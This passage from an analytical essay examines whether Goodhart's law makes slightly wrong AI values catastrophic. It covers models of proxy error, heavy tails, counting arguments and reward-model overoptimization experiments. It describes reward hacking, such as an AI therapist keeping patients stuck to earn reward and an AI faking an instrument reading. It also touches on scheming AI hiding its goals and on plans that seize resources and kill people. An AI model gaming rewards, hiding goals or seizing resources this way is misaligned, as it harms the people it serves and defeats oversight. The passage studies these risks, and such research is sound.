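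The shape of the feasible region also determines whether a tradeoff proxy can lead to total catastrophe, the worst state of all. This requires a state on the frontier that doesn't beat any other state across the board. Cross and colleagues consider such regions possible but not very natural, and say the same about regions where no tradeoff proxy does any harm. For instance, if happiness and beauty didn't compete and each could reach 4, every tradeoff proxy would lead to (4, 4).

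### Means mistaken for ends

A goal can also go wrong by treating something useful as valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell the difference may cook her more vegetables when she would rather have healthier ice cream.

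In this model, an agent's reward at each step depends on its state, and people want the average reward over time to be as high as possible. Here, a state's *promise* means the reward it is likely to lead to later. (Reinforcement learning researchers call this the state's value.) A proxy *conflates* reward and promise if it counts some of a state's promise as reward.

They show the danger in a world with three states:

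- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability, ε, at each step.
- The means state comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The end state has a large reward, M, and then returns the agent to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the others. Its average reward is 0.97, the highest possible. An agent that stays in the means state averages −1, which is the worst.

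Suppose a proxy has the right rewards for the common state and the end state, but gives the means state 1 instead of −1 because that state leads somewhere good. Under the proxy, staying in the means state earns 1 per step and moving on earns an average of 0.99, so the agent stays there forever. This 2-point error in one state's reward, on a scale from −1 to 100, changes the agent's result from the best achievable to the worst.

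The 2ε bound on regret still holds here, with the proxy's largest error in place of ε. An error of 2 points allows a loss of up to 4, and the actual loss is 1.97. But the agent can only achieve averages from −1 to 0.97, so this loss is the largest possible. The reward of 100 makes that range look wider than it is, but no agent can collect it more than about 1% of the time.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any degree of conflation above zero, the agent in this three-state world ends up stuck in the means state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof uses an M above 9/β² and an ε below β/3, where β is the share of promise in the mix. That means an M above 900 for a proxy that is 10% promise, and above 90,000 for one that is 1% promise. But in any one world of this kind, a small enough degree of conflation does no harm, so how fragile the goal is depends partly on the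 environment.

They also explain why training would produce this error. When developers fit a reward model to people's choices between short clips of behavior, they usually assume that people choose the clip with more reward. But people also care about the situation a clip ends in. If each clip is one step long and people judge promise correctly, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals promise plus a constant. In the three-state world with ε = 0.01, an agent trained on this reward gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and promise.

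More data can't fix this, because the error is in how the method interprets the choices. This gives defenders of fragility a reason to expect ruinous errors from training without appealing to the number of possible goals.

In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level, after which there is no more reward. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist doing something similar with patients who have obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI is rewarded for each short success, and cured patients stop coming, it earns the most reward by keeping patients at one minute indefinitely.

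Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a company would presumably notice this and correct it, though another means might then replace the one it had fixed. Their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state world. They expect, but haven't proved, that the same problem occurs wherever good states are hard to revisit and promising but unpleasant states are easy to stay in. They also doubt that real learned rewards will fit their exact definition of conflation.

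The opposite mistake is to treat something people want for its own sake as only a means, as Yudkowsky's mind without boredom does with variety. Human choices alone may not show whether people want variety for itself or as a means, since someone who tries a new restaurant could be looking for a better meal or just for a change.

Designers can reward progress without changing which behavior is best, using a method Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The added rewards cancel out if the agent returns to where it started, so it gains nothing by repeating a useful step. But designers can use this method only if they know which rewards are for progress, and rewards learned from people's choices don't include that information.

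## Proxies that fail at the extremes

Sometimes people can describe the error in a proxy, such as a missing feature or a means mistaken for an end. More often, they know only that the proxy tracks what they want fairly well and has some error somewhere. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of such a proxy to stop tracking what people want once someone optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control.

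This law is not enough to establish the fragility step. Slightly wrong values are a proxy, and strong optimization breaks proxies, but it doesn't follow that the value is lost. Optimizing a broken proxy might only do less good than people hoped, or it might do no good or do harm.

### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

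*Regressional* failure happens because choosing the highest scores on an imperfect measure also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest players will probably be good, but not as good as their height suggests.

*Extremal* failure happens when optimization leads to states where the usual relationship between the proxy and the true value no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge's readings might predict damage well in ordinary weather but badly in a hurricane, because the gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

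*Causal* failure happens when someone increases the proxy without increasing whatever made it a good sign. Suppose better answers tend to be longer because they contain more information. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out, a reward model might learn to favor length, and optimizing for its score would then produce longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial* failure happens when another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

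Any inexact proxy produces regressional failure, but this usually means only that the outcome is worse than the proxy predicted. Extremal failure fits the fragility step best, and Yudkowsky's hypothetical mind without boredom is an example. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure especially scary because an optimizer's behavior can change sharply with little warning.

Causal failure can be just as bad if an agent is powerful enough to set the proxy directly, as a teacher can by changing students' grades. An AI that values a high reading on some instrument wants roughly what people want as long as the instrument works. Once it can fake the reading, it no longer needs to do anything for people.

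Adversarial failure requires a second agent whose goals already differ from people's. A scheming AI would be an example, but its good behavior in training could hide goals that are far from the true ones, whereas fragility is about the damage a small error can do.

### Error that is independent of true value

Call an option's true value V and the proxy's error X, so the option's proxy score is V + X. Suppose V and X are independent, meaning that knowing V doesn't help you predict X. Suppose also that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

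An option with a proxy score of t then has an expected true value of t/2. V and X have the same distribution and equal weight in the sum, so on average each makes up half of it.

Choosing from more options therefore keeps raising the expected true value. An agent that picks the option with the highest proxy score gets an expected true value of about 2.3 when choosing from 1,000 random options and about 3.4 when choosing from a million. If it could see true value directly, it would get about 3.2 and 4.9. In both cases the agent using the proxy gets 71% of the possible gain, which equals the correlation between the proxy and true value. If the error's standard deviation were 0.1, the share would be 99.5% however many options the agent chose from, so under these assumptions a slightly wrong proxy loses very little.

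A *heavy-tailed* error takes extreme values much more often than a normal one. Formally, the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In the last column of the table, the error is heavy-tailed instead of normal. It follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the probability that it exceeds a large x falls roughly as 1/x³. True value is still normally distributed, and an average option is worth 0.

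| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, choosing options with higher scores helps at first, but an option with an extremely high score is worth hardly more than an average one. About one option in 7,000 scores above 20 and one in 900,000 above 100, so a strong optimizer would find them.

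To score 20, an excellent option with V = 3 needs an error of 17, while an average option with V = 0 needs an error of 20. Average options are about 90 times as common. If the error is normal, an error of 17 is so much more likely than one of 20 that it more than offsets the rarity of excellent options. If the error is heavy-tailed, an error of 17 is only about twice as likely, so most of the top scores belong to ordinary options with very large errors.

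Shrinking a heavy-tailed error delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. If the error is a hundredth as large, the expected true value is 5.0 at a score of 5, 4.1 at a score of 6 and 0.7 at a score of 7. Fewer than one option in a hundred million scores above 6, so a weak optimizer would never run into the problem, but an unlimited one still ends up with nothing better than average. This is consistent with the 2ε bound, because a heavy-tailed error has no largest value, however small it is on average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises optimizing without restraint if an independent error is light-tailed, and not optimizing too hard if it is heavy-tailed.

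*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both results for broad families of distributions. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of options scoring above a threshold t approaches the overall average as t grows. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, that expected value grows without limit.

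### Penalties for leaving the original model

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The standard penalty uses the *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and original probabilities. Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient is similar but averages the ratio itself. Developers hope the penalty will keep the model among responses that the reward model scores accurately.

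Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed. For any target reward, and any limit on the divergence, some model exceeds the target while staying within the limit. They construct one:

1. Choose a very high score t that the original model almost never reaches.
2. Raise the probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, and scale down the probability of all other responses to make room.
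3. The average reward rises by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of the responses now score above t.
4. As t grows, the divergence shrinks toward zero.

Suppose the original model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. If t is 1,000, the new model scores above it 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.15. If t is a million, the new model scores above it one time in 100,000, and the divergence is about 0.0003. The average reward rises by about 10 or more in both cases. If the original chance had a light tail, such as e^−t, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, so the penalty would limit the exploit.

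The new model behaves almost exactly like the original, but very occasionally gives a response with an extremely high score. If true value is light-tailed, the new model's average true value is therefore no higher than the original's. "Catastrophic" in the paper's title means only that the training doesn't raise average true value, and Kwa and colleagues don't prove that it does harm. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) treats an "extinction-level" version of Goodhart's law as a question that earlier papers on the law don't directly address.

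The theorem also shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with the usual penalty is more likely to find models with a high reward and a large divergence, and these might be much better than the original. They worry more about developers holding the divergence at a fixed level, because training could then produce more extreme exploits by lowering the quality of the model's ordinary answers.

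They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards appeared roughly normally distributed on text from a language model, but one reward model's results on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text with unusually high rewards. Giving the best text they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a divergence of more than 13. This suggests light tails, although they could not search every possible text, since there are more than 10^2000.

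Other experiments have found that true quality can fall as optimization continues, which light-tailed, independent error can't explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect the error depends on true value.

### When the error depends on true value

Selecting options by a proxy can give worse results on average than choosing at random only if the proxy's error depends on the options' true value. If the error is independent of true value, a better option needs less error to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Independent error can still waste the agent's effort.

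Kwa and colleagues give an example of how dependence can matter even without heavy tails. True value is standard normal, and the proxy is exactly right except for ordinary options, those with a true value between −1 and 1. For these, it has a normal error with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of true value, so the proxy isn't biased. But at very high scores, ordinary options with a lucky error far outnumber options that really are that good, so true value stops rising. (They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the options at the top of the unreliable range need the least luck.)

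If we move the unreliable range to between −3 and −2, the same mechanism does harm. The highest scores now go to bad options with large positive errors, and expected true value approaches −2. The proxy is still right on average at every level of true value, and its error still has light tails.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm can be unlimited. In its example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heavier for worse options. As selection becomes more extreme, the top scores come from worse and worse options, and expected true value falls without limit.

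They also simulate a recommendation system. Each of 100,000 versions shows a user a series of items, and after each one the user says whether the next should be higher or lower on some scale. The versions differ only in how far they adjust after each answer. The user's taste drifts toward what they have already seen, but the proxy used to predict their satisfaction underestimates this drift.

The proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, but the version it scores highest has a true satisfaction of 986, which is 98% less than the best version's 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this compelling evidence, and their measure of satisfaction is very sensitive to small mismatches. An item that exactly matches the user's current taste is worth 100,000, while one that misses by 0.01 is worth about 9,000.

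### Weak, strong and benign forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify proxies by their correlation with true value among the options with the highest scores. In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, this correlation approaches zero, so further optimization is useless. In the *strong* form it becomes negative, so further optimization is harmful.

The weak form can preserve most of the value. Suppose true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of it and exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.1. As the agent selects harder, expected true value rises to 0.90 and stays there.

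If the error instead follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the result is the strong form. Expected true value rises, then falls back to 0.5, its average without optimization. The correlation turns negative because when an option needs a large error to reach a given score, a power-law error tends to overshoot in proportion to the size needed. In one such case, among options that score above 10, perfect options average 16.0 and worthless ones average 16.7, because the worthless options need a larger error to reach 10. The agent never does worse than a random choice, so the harm is relative to stopping earlier.

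If true value and an independent error both follow power laws, the correlation between true value and the proxy among the top scores depends on which has the heavier tail. The correlation approaches 1 if true value does and becomes negative if the error does.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective an agent can safely be. If the proxy's correlation with true value is 0.9, the agent shouldn't select more narrowly than the top 49% of options, and if it is 0.99, no more narrowly than the top 14%. But this isn't a general limit. In one of their cases with two power laws, the rule would put the danger point at about the top one in 256, but true value doesn't start to fall until about the top one in four million.

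Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define each form by what happens to true value. In the benign form, the correlation between proxy and true value approaches zero among the top scores, but true value still goes to its maximum. In the weak form, true value stays below some level short of its maximum. In the strong form, it falls to its minimum. The power-law case in which true value returns to 0.5 is weak by these definitions, because 0.5 is the average, not the minimum.

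The example with two normal distributions is benign, and Majka and El-Mhamdi extend it to errors that depend on true value. If true value has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then the expected true value of options scoring above t grows roughly as:

t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is t/2. In general, it is negative only if a + c is negative, meaning the proxy was already negatively correlated with true value before any optimization. So if the two are jointly normal, optimization can't turn a helpful proxy into a harmful one.

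In one example of the strong form, true value has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the power-law error tends to be large when true value is small. A lighter tail makes the outcome worse, because extreme errors are rarer and therefore stronger evidence of a low true value. If the error's tail falls as 1/x², options scoring above 100 can have an expected true value of about 1/10,000. If it falls as 1/x³, that value can be about 1/1,000,000. So the heaviness of the tail doesn't by itself determine how much harm optimization does.

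### Is the strong form the default?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call the strong form a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimization. They argue that developers can't fully specify what they want, and that training wouldn't satisfy the specification exactly even if they could, so some discrepancy is certain. They write that the strong form can be avoided only if this discrepancy has a thinner tail than true value, which they think is unlikely because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves unconstrained.

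The first half of this argument is strong. It includes the claim that far more functions fit the training data than are correct, but it doesn't need a count, and neither does Carlsmith's premise that AIs' motivations won't be exactly right.

The second half is much weaker. Maier and colleagues don't measure any tails, and they argue that nobody can, because nobody can write down the true goal. That is a reason to be unsure which form applies, but it doesn't make the strong form more likely than the others. The rewards that Kwa and colleagues measured mostly looked light-tailed, although this is limited evidence about errors in an AI's values.

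The condition they give for avoiding the strong form is also stricter than it needs to be. If true value and error are independent and normally distributed, optimization keeps helping even when the error has the larger variance. In the exponential example, true value never exceeds 1, so the error has the heavier tail, yet the agent keeps 90% of the value.

Large errors are possible when a proxy leaves many features unconstrained. But optimization does worse than a random choice only if the largest overestimates fall on bad options. Competition for resources could cause this, and Maier and colleagues argue that optimization will sacrifice omitted features for small gains in the proxy. Their argument needs the assumptions about floors and tradeoffs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which the results about tails don't supply.

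Another difference is that they use "optimization" to mean the developers' search through possible settings of a network for one that scores well, while the fragility step is about a trained AI optimizing the world. Their proposal to limit how far developers optimize a system rests on a more modest claim, that nobody can tell in advance where further optimization will start to do harm. That claim seems right even if the strong form isn't the default.

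### What decides the outcome

The table shows how extreme selection turns out under different assumptions about the error.

| Assumption | Expected true value under extreme selection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True value and error are jointly normal, and the proxy starts out positively correlated with true value | Keeps rising | Beneficial |
| Both follow power laws, the error is independent, and true value has the heavier tail | Keeps rising | Beneficial |
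| True value is bounded, and the error is independent and exponential | Levels off, near the maximum if the error is small | Wasted effort after a point |
| The error is independent, with a much heavier tail than true value | Rises, then returns to the average | Wasted effort |
| The proxy is least reliable for ordinary options | Levels off at an ordinary value | Wasted effort |
| The proxy is least reliable for bad options | Falls below the average, possibly without limit | Harm |

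An optimizer that does no better than picking an average option may still be bad enough for the fragility step, depending on what the options are. If they are a language model's usual responses, an average one is an ordinary answer, and the optimizer has only wasted computing time. If they are all the possible arrangements of the matter in the solar system, almost none of them contain living people. An AI that replaced the present world with an average arrangement would destroy everything people value, even though the result was no worse than the average option.

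## Whether Goodhart arguments rely on counting outcomes

The claim that an average arrangement of the solar system's matter contains no living people is about proportions. Lifeless arrangements vastly outnumber the rest, just as bad goals are supposed to outnumber good ones. If the fragility step uses that proportion to predict what a powerful AI would do, it relies on the same inference that failed for overfitting.

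Carlsmith reconstructs the Goodhart argument in a form that relies on counting outcomes. A slightly wrong value function may correlate with the true one in familiar situations, but the correlation breaks down in the much larger space that an extreme optimizer searches. Knowing that a state has the highest possible score on the wrong function then gives you no information about its true value, so you should expect it to be as valuable as a random state. Anyone who finds a random arrangement of matter worthless should therefore expect the optimizer's result to be worthless. Carlsmith calls this version imprecise and notes that a defender has to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

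### Counting states and plans

Strong optimizers produce states that a random draw almost never would, so the average state is a poor guide to what they do. Living people and paperclips are both rare among possible arrangements of matter. Almost no random arrangement consists entirely of paperclips, yet a paperclip maximizer would make one.

In the earlier example of a thousand yes-or-no questions, let value be the fraction of good answers. The average state has a value of 0.5, and fewer than one state in 10^277 has a value of 0.99 or more. A perfect optimizer whose proxy has ten wrong answers still reaches a state with a value of 0.99, although someone who counted states would have predicted 0.5.

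The clearest count of this kind is in Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines picking a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as a fast computer simulation of a human brain. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because plans are more likely to succeed if they include gathering resources and removing threats, and people are both a threat and a source of useful atoms. He grants that some successful plans are safe, but says the "vast majority" are not. He adds that current machine learning is on track to produce something more like a random plan than like the plans of brilliant humans.

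The overfitting parallel from *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also applies to search. Just as training doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit its data, a search doesn't pick at random among the plans that would succeed. For example, a driver crossing a ten-by-ten grid of city blocks from one corner to the opposite one has about 1.6 × 10^24 routes that don't pass the same intersection twice, and only 184,756 of them are as short as possible. Nearly all of these routes take long detours, but a navigation program finds a short one every time.

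Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's remark that you don't have a 50-50 chance of winning the lottery just because "either you win or you don't". That is a good reply to people who treat doom and survival as equally likely for lack of a better idea. But counting tickets gives the right odds only because the organizers make every ticket equally likely to win, and nobody has made every plan equally likely. One commenter on Bensinger's post suggests sampling from the network settings that are simple and do well in training. This is closer to what training does, but a defender of the counting argument would then have to show that most of those settings lead to dangerous plans.

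The objection is weaker against Bensinger's reasons than against his "vast majority" claim. If gathering resources raises a plan's chance of success, a search that ranks plans by that chance will favor plans that include it, however many plans don't. This causal claim doesn't depend on counting plans. But it describes a search that scores plans on one technological goal. An AI with slightly wrong values would score them on nearly everything people care about, so a plan that kills everyone would normally score badly.

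### Why a maximizer finds the errors

A defender of fragility can argue without the random draw. A maximizer takes the state with the highest proxy score, so the outcome depends on where the proxy errs rather than on how many states are bad. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* compares this to an auction. Even if the bidders' estimates are right on average, the winner is probably someone who overestimated. Similarly, an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick an overestimated one.

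Yudkowsky gives an example with ten options. Five are worth 10, and the agent's estimates of them have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The agent will probably choose a bad option. We can change the numbers of good and bad options to see how much the count matters.

| Good options (worth 10) | Bad options (worth −20) | Chance of choosing a bad one |
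|---|---|---|
| 5, error of 2 | 5, error of 100 | 90% |
| 1,000,000, error of 2 | 5, error of 100 | 88% |
| 5, error of 100 | 1,000,000, error of 2 | 1% |

In the second row, only about one option in 200,000 is bad, but the agent still usually picks a bad one. In the third row, the agent almost never picks a bad one, even though bad options outnumber good ones by 200,000 to one. The reply is therefore right that fragility doesn't depend only on how many outcomes are bad.

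An agent that knew which of its estimates were unreliable could discount them. Yudkowsky answers that this requires accurate knowledge of the errors, and that a wide enough search would find flaws in that knowledge too.

But a defender who gives this reply must also support the claim that a proxy's largest overestimates fall on bad states. The third row shows what happens if they fall on good ones. Yudkowsky admits that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the problem.

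Some error near the best state is easy to establish, but it does little harm. Gyges discusses a passage in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about an AI that keeps people but changes them, as humans turned wolves into dogs, because people as they are would not be its "favorite things". Gyges calls this a counting argument. It doesn't have to be one. Suppose true value is 1 − x², so that x = 0 is ideal, and the proxy adds a small error of 0.1x. The proxy's highest point is then at x = 0.05. The AI does change things, and we didn't have to count anything to see that. But the true value there is 0.9975, so people lose almost nothing. (Many small losses of this kind could add up if x were one of hundreds of dimensions.)

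Catastrophe usually requires the proxy to have a separate, higher peak. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI trained to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness fills space with microscopic smiley faces. He loosely suggests that such a proxy has many peaks, including real happiness, and that the highest one has little true value.

The argument can rely on counting again here if it assumes that each peak is equally likely to be the highest. If there were a million peaks, the good one would then almost certainly not be the highest. But this indifference assumption is strange for a near miss, which by definition resembles the true value function.

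A better version of the argument counts the chances for the proxy to be wrong. Suppose the best state is worth 1 and the proxy scores it correctly. Every other region of the world is worth 0, and the proxy's score for each has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A region outscores the best state only if its error is above ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about 8 × 10^−24. But if the world has 100 dimensions and we split each in half, there are about 10^30 regions, so millions of them outscore the best state. With a standard deviation of 0.05, almost certainly none do.

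The number of regions matters in this example only together with an assumption about errors. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. A network uses the same parameters to score every state, so its errors in different regions may be closely related, and there may be far fewer than 10^30 separate chances of a large error.

### From possible to likely

The existence theorems don't rely on counting outcomes. Cross and colleagues need only one catastrophic proxy that passes the researchers' test to show that passing doesn't guarantee safety. But the expected loss also depends on how likely each error is, and the theorems establish only how bad the worst error can be.

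Cross and colleagues say that estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a *prior* over proxies, meaning a probability for each proxy that training might produce. They suggest a *simplicity prior*, which gives simpler functions a higher probability, because training seems more likely to produce simple functions. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

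A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, and a *universal Turing machine* is one that can run any program. Choosing a universal Turing machine is like choosing a programming language. A simplicity prior comes from feeding the machine random bits as its program. A function's probability is the chance that the random program outputs it. Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so functions with short programs are more likely.

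In a follow-up post, *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, one of the researchers explains how this choice can push the probability of catastrophe almost anywhere. A version of the construction runs as follows:

1. Start with any universal machine and pick one catastrophic proxy that passes the test.
2. Build a new machine that reads the first ten bits of its program. If all ten are 0, it runs the rest of the program on the old machine.
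3. If it finds a 1 among those bits, it stops reading and outputs the catastrophic proxy.

The new machine can still run every program, so it is universal. But random bits now produce the catastrophic proxy at least 99.9% of the time. If you build in a harmless proxy instead, the probability of catastrophe among proxies that pass falls below 0.1%.

Neither machine is a sensible model of training. A more natural choice is an ordinary programming language, in which a spike at a terrible state takes extra code. Suppose the spike adds 20 bits. A proxy with that spike is then about a million times less likely than one without it. But there are about a million different strings of 20 bits, so if most of them described some ruinous spike, the spiked proxies would together be about as likely as the clean one. Even with an ordinary language, then, we would still have to work out how many short additions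 are ruinous and whether training behaves anything like this prior.

A commenter on the post doubts that it does. Developers train AIs on enormous amounts of data, so a learned value function could be about as complex as the data, and it seems unsafe to rule that out.

More evidence can sometimes make the choice of language irrelevant. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains that people who start from different simplicity priors will almost surely come to agree in their predictions as they see more data. If one person's language favors endless zeros and another's favors ten zeros followed by ones, the eleventh digit will show which was right. Neth adds that these priors are not computable, and that computable approximations to them don't always converge.

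Convergence also doesn't help with a spike in cases the data doesn't cover. Data changes the relative probability of two value functions only if they assign the data different probabilities. Suppose a prior makes a harmless proxy a thousand times as likely as one with a spike, and the two agree on every case developers can check. After a million such cases, the ratio is still a thousand to one. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* draws a similar contrast between asteroids and AI. Years without an asteroid impact are evidence about how often impacts happen, and enough of them will outweigh any initial estimate. For AI, people start from different frameworks, and no comparable record forces them to agree.

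The objection to counting doesn't apply to the existence theorems, but it does apply to anyone who uses them to make a forecast by treating all the proxies that pass a test as equally likely. The optimistic forecast also relies on an unsupported assumption about which proxies are likely. Cross and colleagues expect that the most natural proxies passing a strict test would be well aligned, but "natural" has to mean natural for the training process, and nobody has specified a prior that captures this.

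### What could justify a distribution for the error

The heavy-tail results rely on proportions, because they require ordinary options to be much more common than excellent ones. Whether this is a fault depends on where the options come from.

In best-of-N selection, a language model draws the candidate outputs with probabilities that people can measure, so counting outcomes is as sound as it is for dice. But nobody draws possible futures for a superintelligence to choose from. The modeler has to choose the distribution over futures, and the "average" to which true value returns depends on that choice.

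Claims about the distribution of the error need evidence too. Measurement can provide some, but samples are least informative about the rare errors that matter most. If people check 10,000 random options and find no error above some dangerous size, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.03% of options have one. An agent that searches a million options could still find as many as 300 such errors.

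An account of how errors arise would also help determine how heavy the tail of their distribution is. If an error is the sum of many small independent mistakes, its distribution is roughly normal, though this approximation is least reliable far out in the tail. If the mistakes multiply, the distribution is closer to lognormal, which is heavy-tailed. Until developers know how a network's mistakes combine, they can't choose between these distributions or act on the advice in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which depends on how heavy the tail is.

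A hard limit on the error would be more conclusive than either of these, because the 2ε bound would then apply, but developers usually can't guarantee such a limit.

The shape of the tail isn't enough to show that optimization does harm, either. *Constructing Goodhart* describes how surprisingly hard it is to build a model in which optimizing an almost-right goal gives worse results than not optimizing at all. Error that is unrelated to true value usually doesn't produce this result. Someone who argues that value is fragile therefore needs evidence about how the error varies with true value, especially in the worst states, which people have observed least.

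### Competition for resources

The proof of the argument from omitted features holds however common bad goals or bad states are, so the argument doesn't depend on a distribution over them. Neth shows that his two conditions for harm require only a ranking of states, not a numerical scale of value.

Counting arguments are vulnerable to redescription, as Bertrand's paradox shows. In a Goodhart argument, redescribing the features of value can change what we call an omission, but it doesn't change the outcome the agent reaches. Suppose we replace happiness and beauty with two new features, their sum and their difference. A proxy that counts only happiness now depends on both features, since adding them and halving the result gives happiness. The agent still ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

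The argument requires an omitted feature that matters and a reason to expect training to omit it. Suppose people value a hundred features, and training independently omits each one with a probability of 1%. The chance that it omits at least one is 63%. If only five of the hundred would be ruinous to lose, the chance of ruin is about 5%. This calculation counts features, but the 1% represents how often training omits a given feature, which people can investigate, rather than a share of goal space.

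| Argument | What it counts | Does the objection to counting apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Most possible goals are bad, so an AI's goals will be | Goals | Yes |
| Most possible states are bad, so an optimizer's state will be | Outcomes | Yes |
| Most plans that achieve an ambitious goal are deadly | Plans | Yes, but not to the claim that seizing resources helps plans succeed |
| A maximizer seeks out a proxy's overestimates | Nothing, unless it appeals to the number of peaks or chances for error | No, but it needs evidence that the overestimates fall on bad states |
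| Some near proxy is catastrophic | Nothing | No, unless someone infers a likelihood by treating proxies as equally likely |
| A heavy-tailed error defeats strong selection | Options, weighted by an assumed distribution | Not if something really draws the options that way. Otherwise, yes |
| Competition for resources drives omitted features to their minimum | Nothing | No, but it needs an omitted feature that matters |
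| An agent gets stuck on a means that its proxy treats as an end | Nothing | No, but it needs training to confuse the two, and a world where the agent can get stuck |

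## Evidence from trained systems and from differences between people

Most of the arguments that survive the objection to counting depend on what errors training leaves and how those errors affect the results of optimization. Some evidence is available from existing cases where values or judgments are close but not identical. A reward model roughly matches the judgments it learned from, and two neighbors roughly agree about what makes a life good. Researchers can optimize a reward model as hard as their computers allow and observe the results. The evidence from people is much less direct, because nobody has ever optimized the whole world for one neighbor's values.

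### A reward model in place of people

Measuring how much true value an optimizer loses requires knowing the true value, and asking people to judge enough answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model compared pairs of answers from a language model, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the language model's answers for each proxy's score, by best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

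As optimization continued, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by *s*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. They set the average gold score of the original model's answers to 0. These formulas then fit the gold score well:

best-of-N: s × (α − β × s)

reinforcement learning: s × (α − β × ln s)

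The constant α mainly reflects the early gains, and β the later damage. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula when they had only seen results for selecting from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The formulas also imply that enough optimization makes the answers worse than they were at the start. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at s = α/2β and is back to 0, where it started, at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it is back to 0 at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Whether a best-of-N system would ever get that far depends on how early the peak comes. If the score peaks when the system chooses among 10 answers, it is back to 0 at about 740 answers. If it peaks at 1,000 answers, it is back to 0 at about 50 billion. Beyond these points both formulas fall without limit, which can't be literally true if answers have a maximum length,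 because the number of possible answers is then finite.

The effect of proxy size matters most for the fragility step. β falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger. In the best-of-N formula, if α stays the same, halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. So for a fixed amount of optimization, a somewhat better proxy gives a somewhat better result, with no sign that loss jumps to 95% for any error above zero. But the same formulas imply that any β above zero eventually ruins the outcome, so whether these results are reassuring depends on how much optimization one expects.

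Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result is weak evidence against the idea that a more capable system will always find a proxy's flaws sooner.

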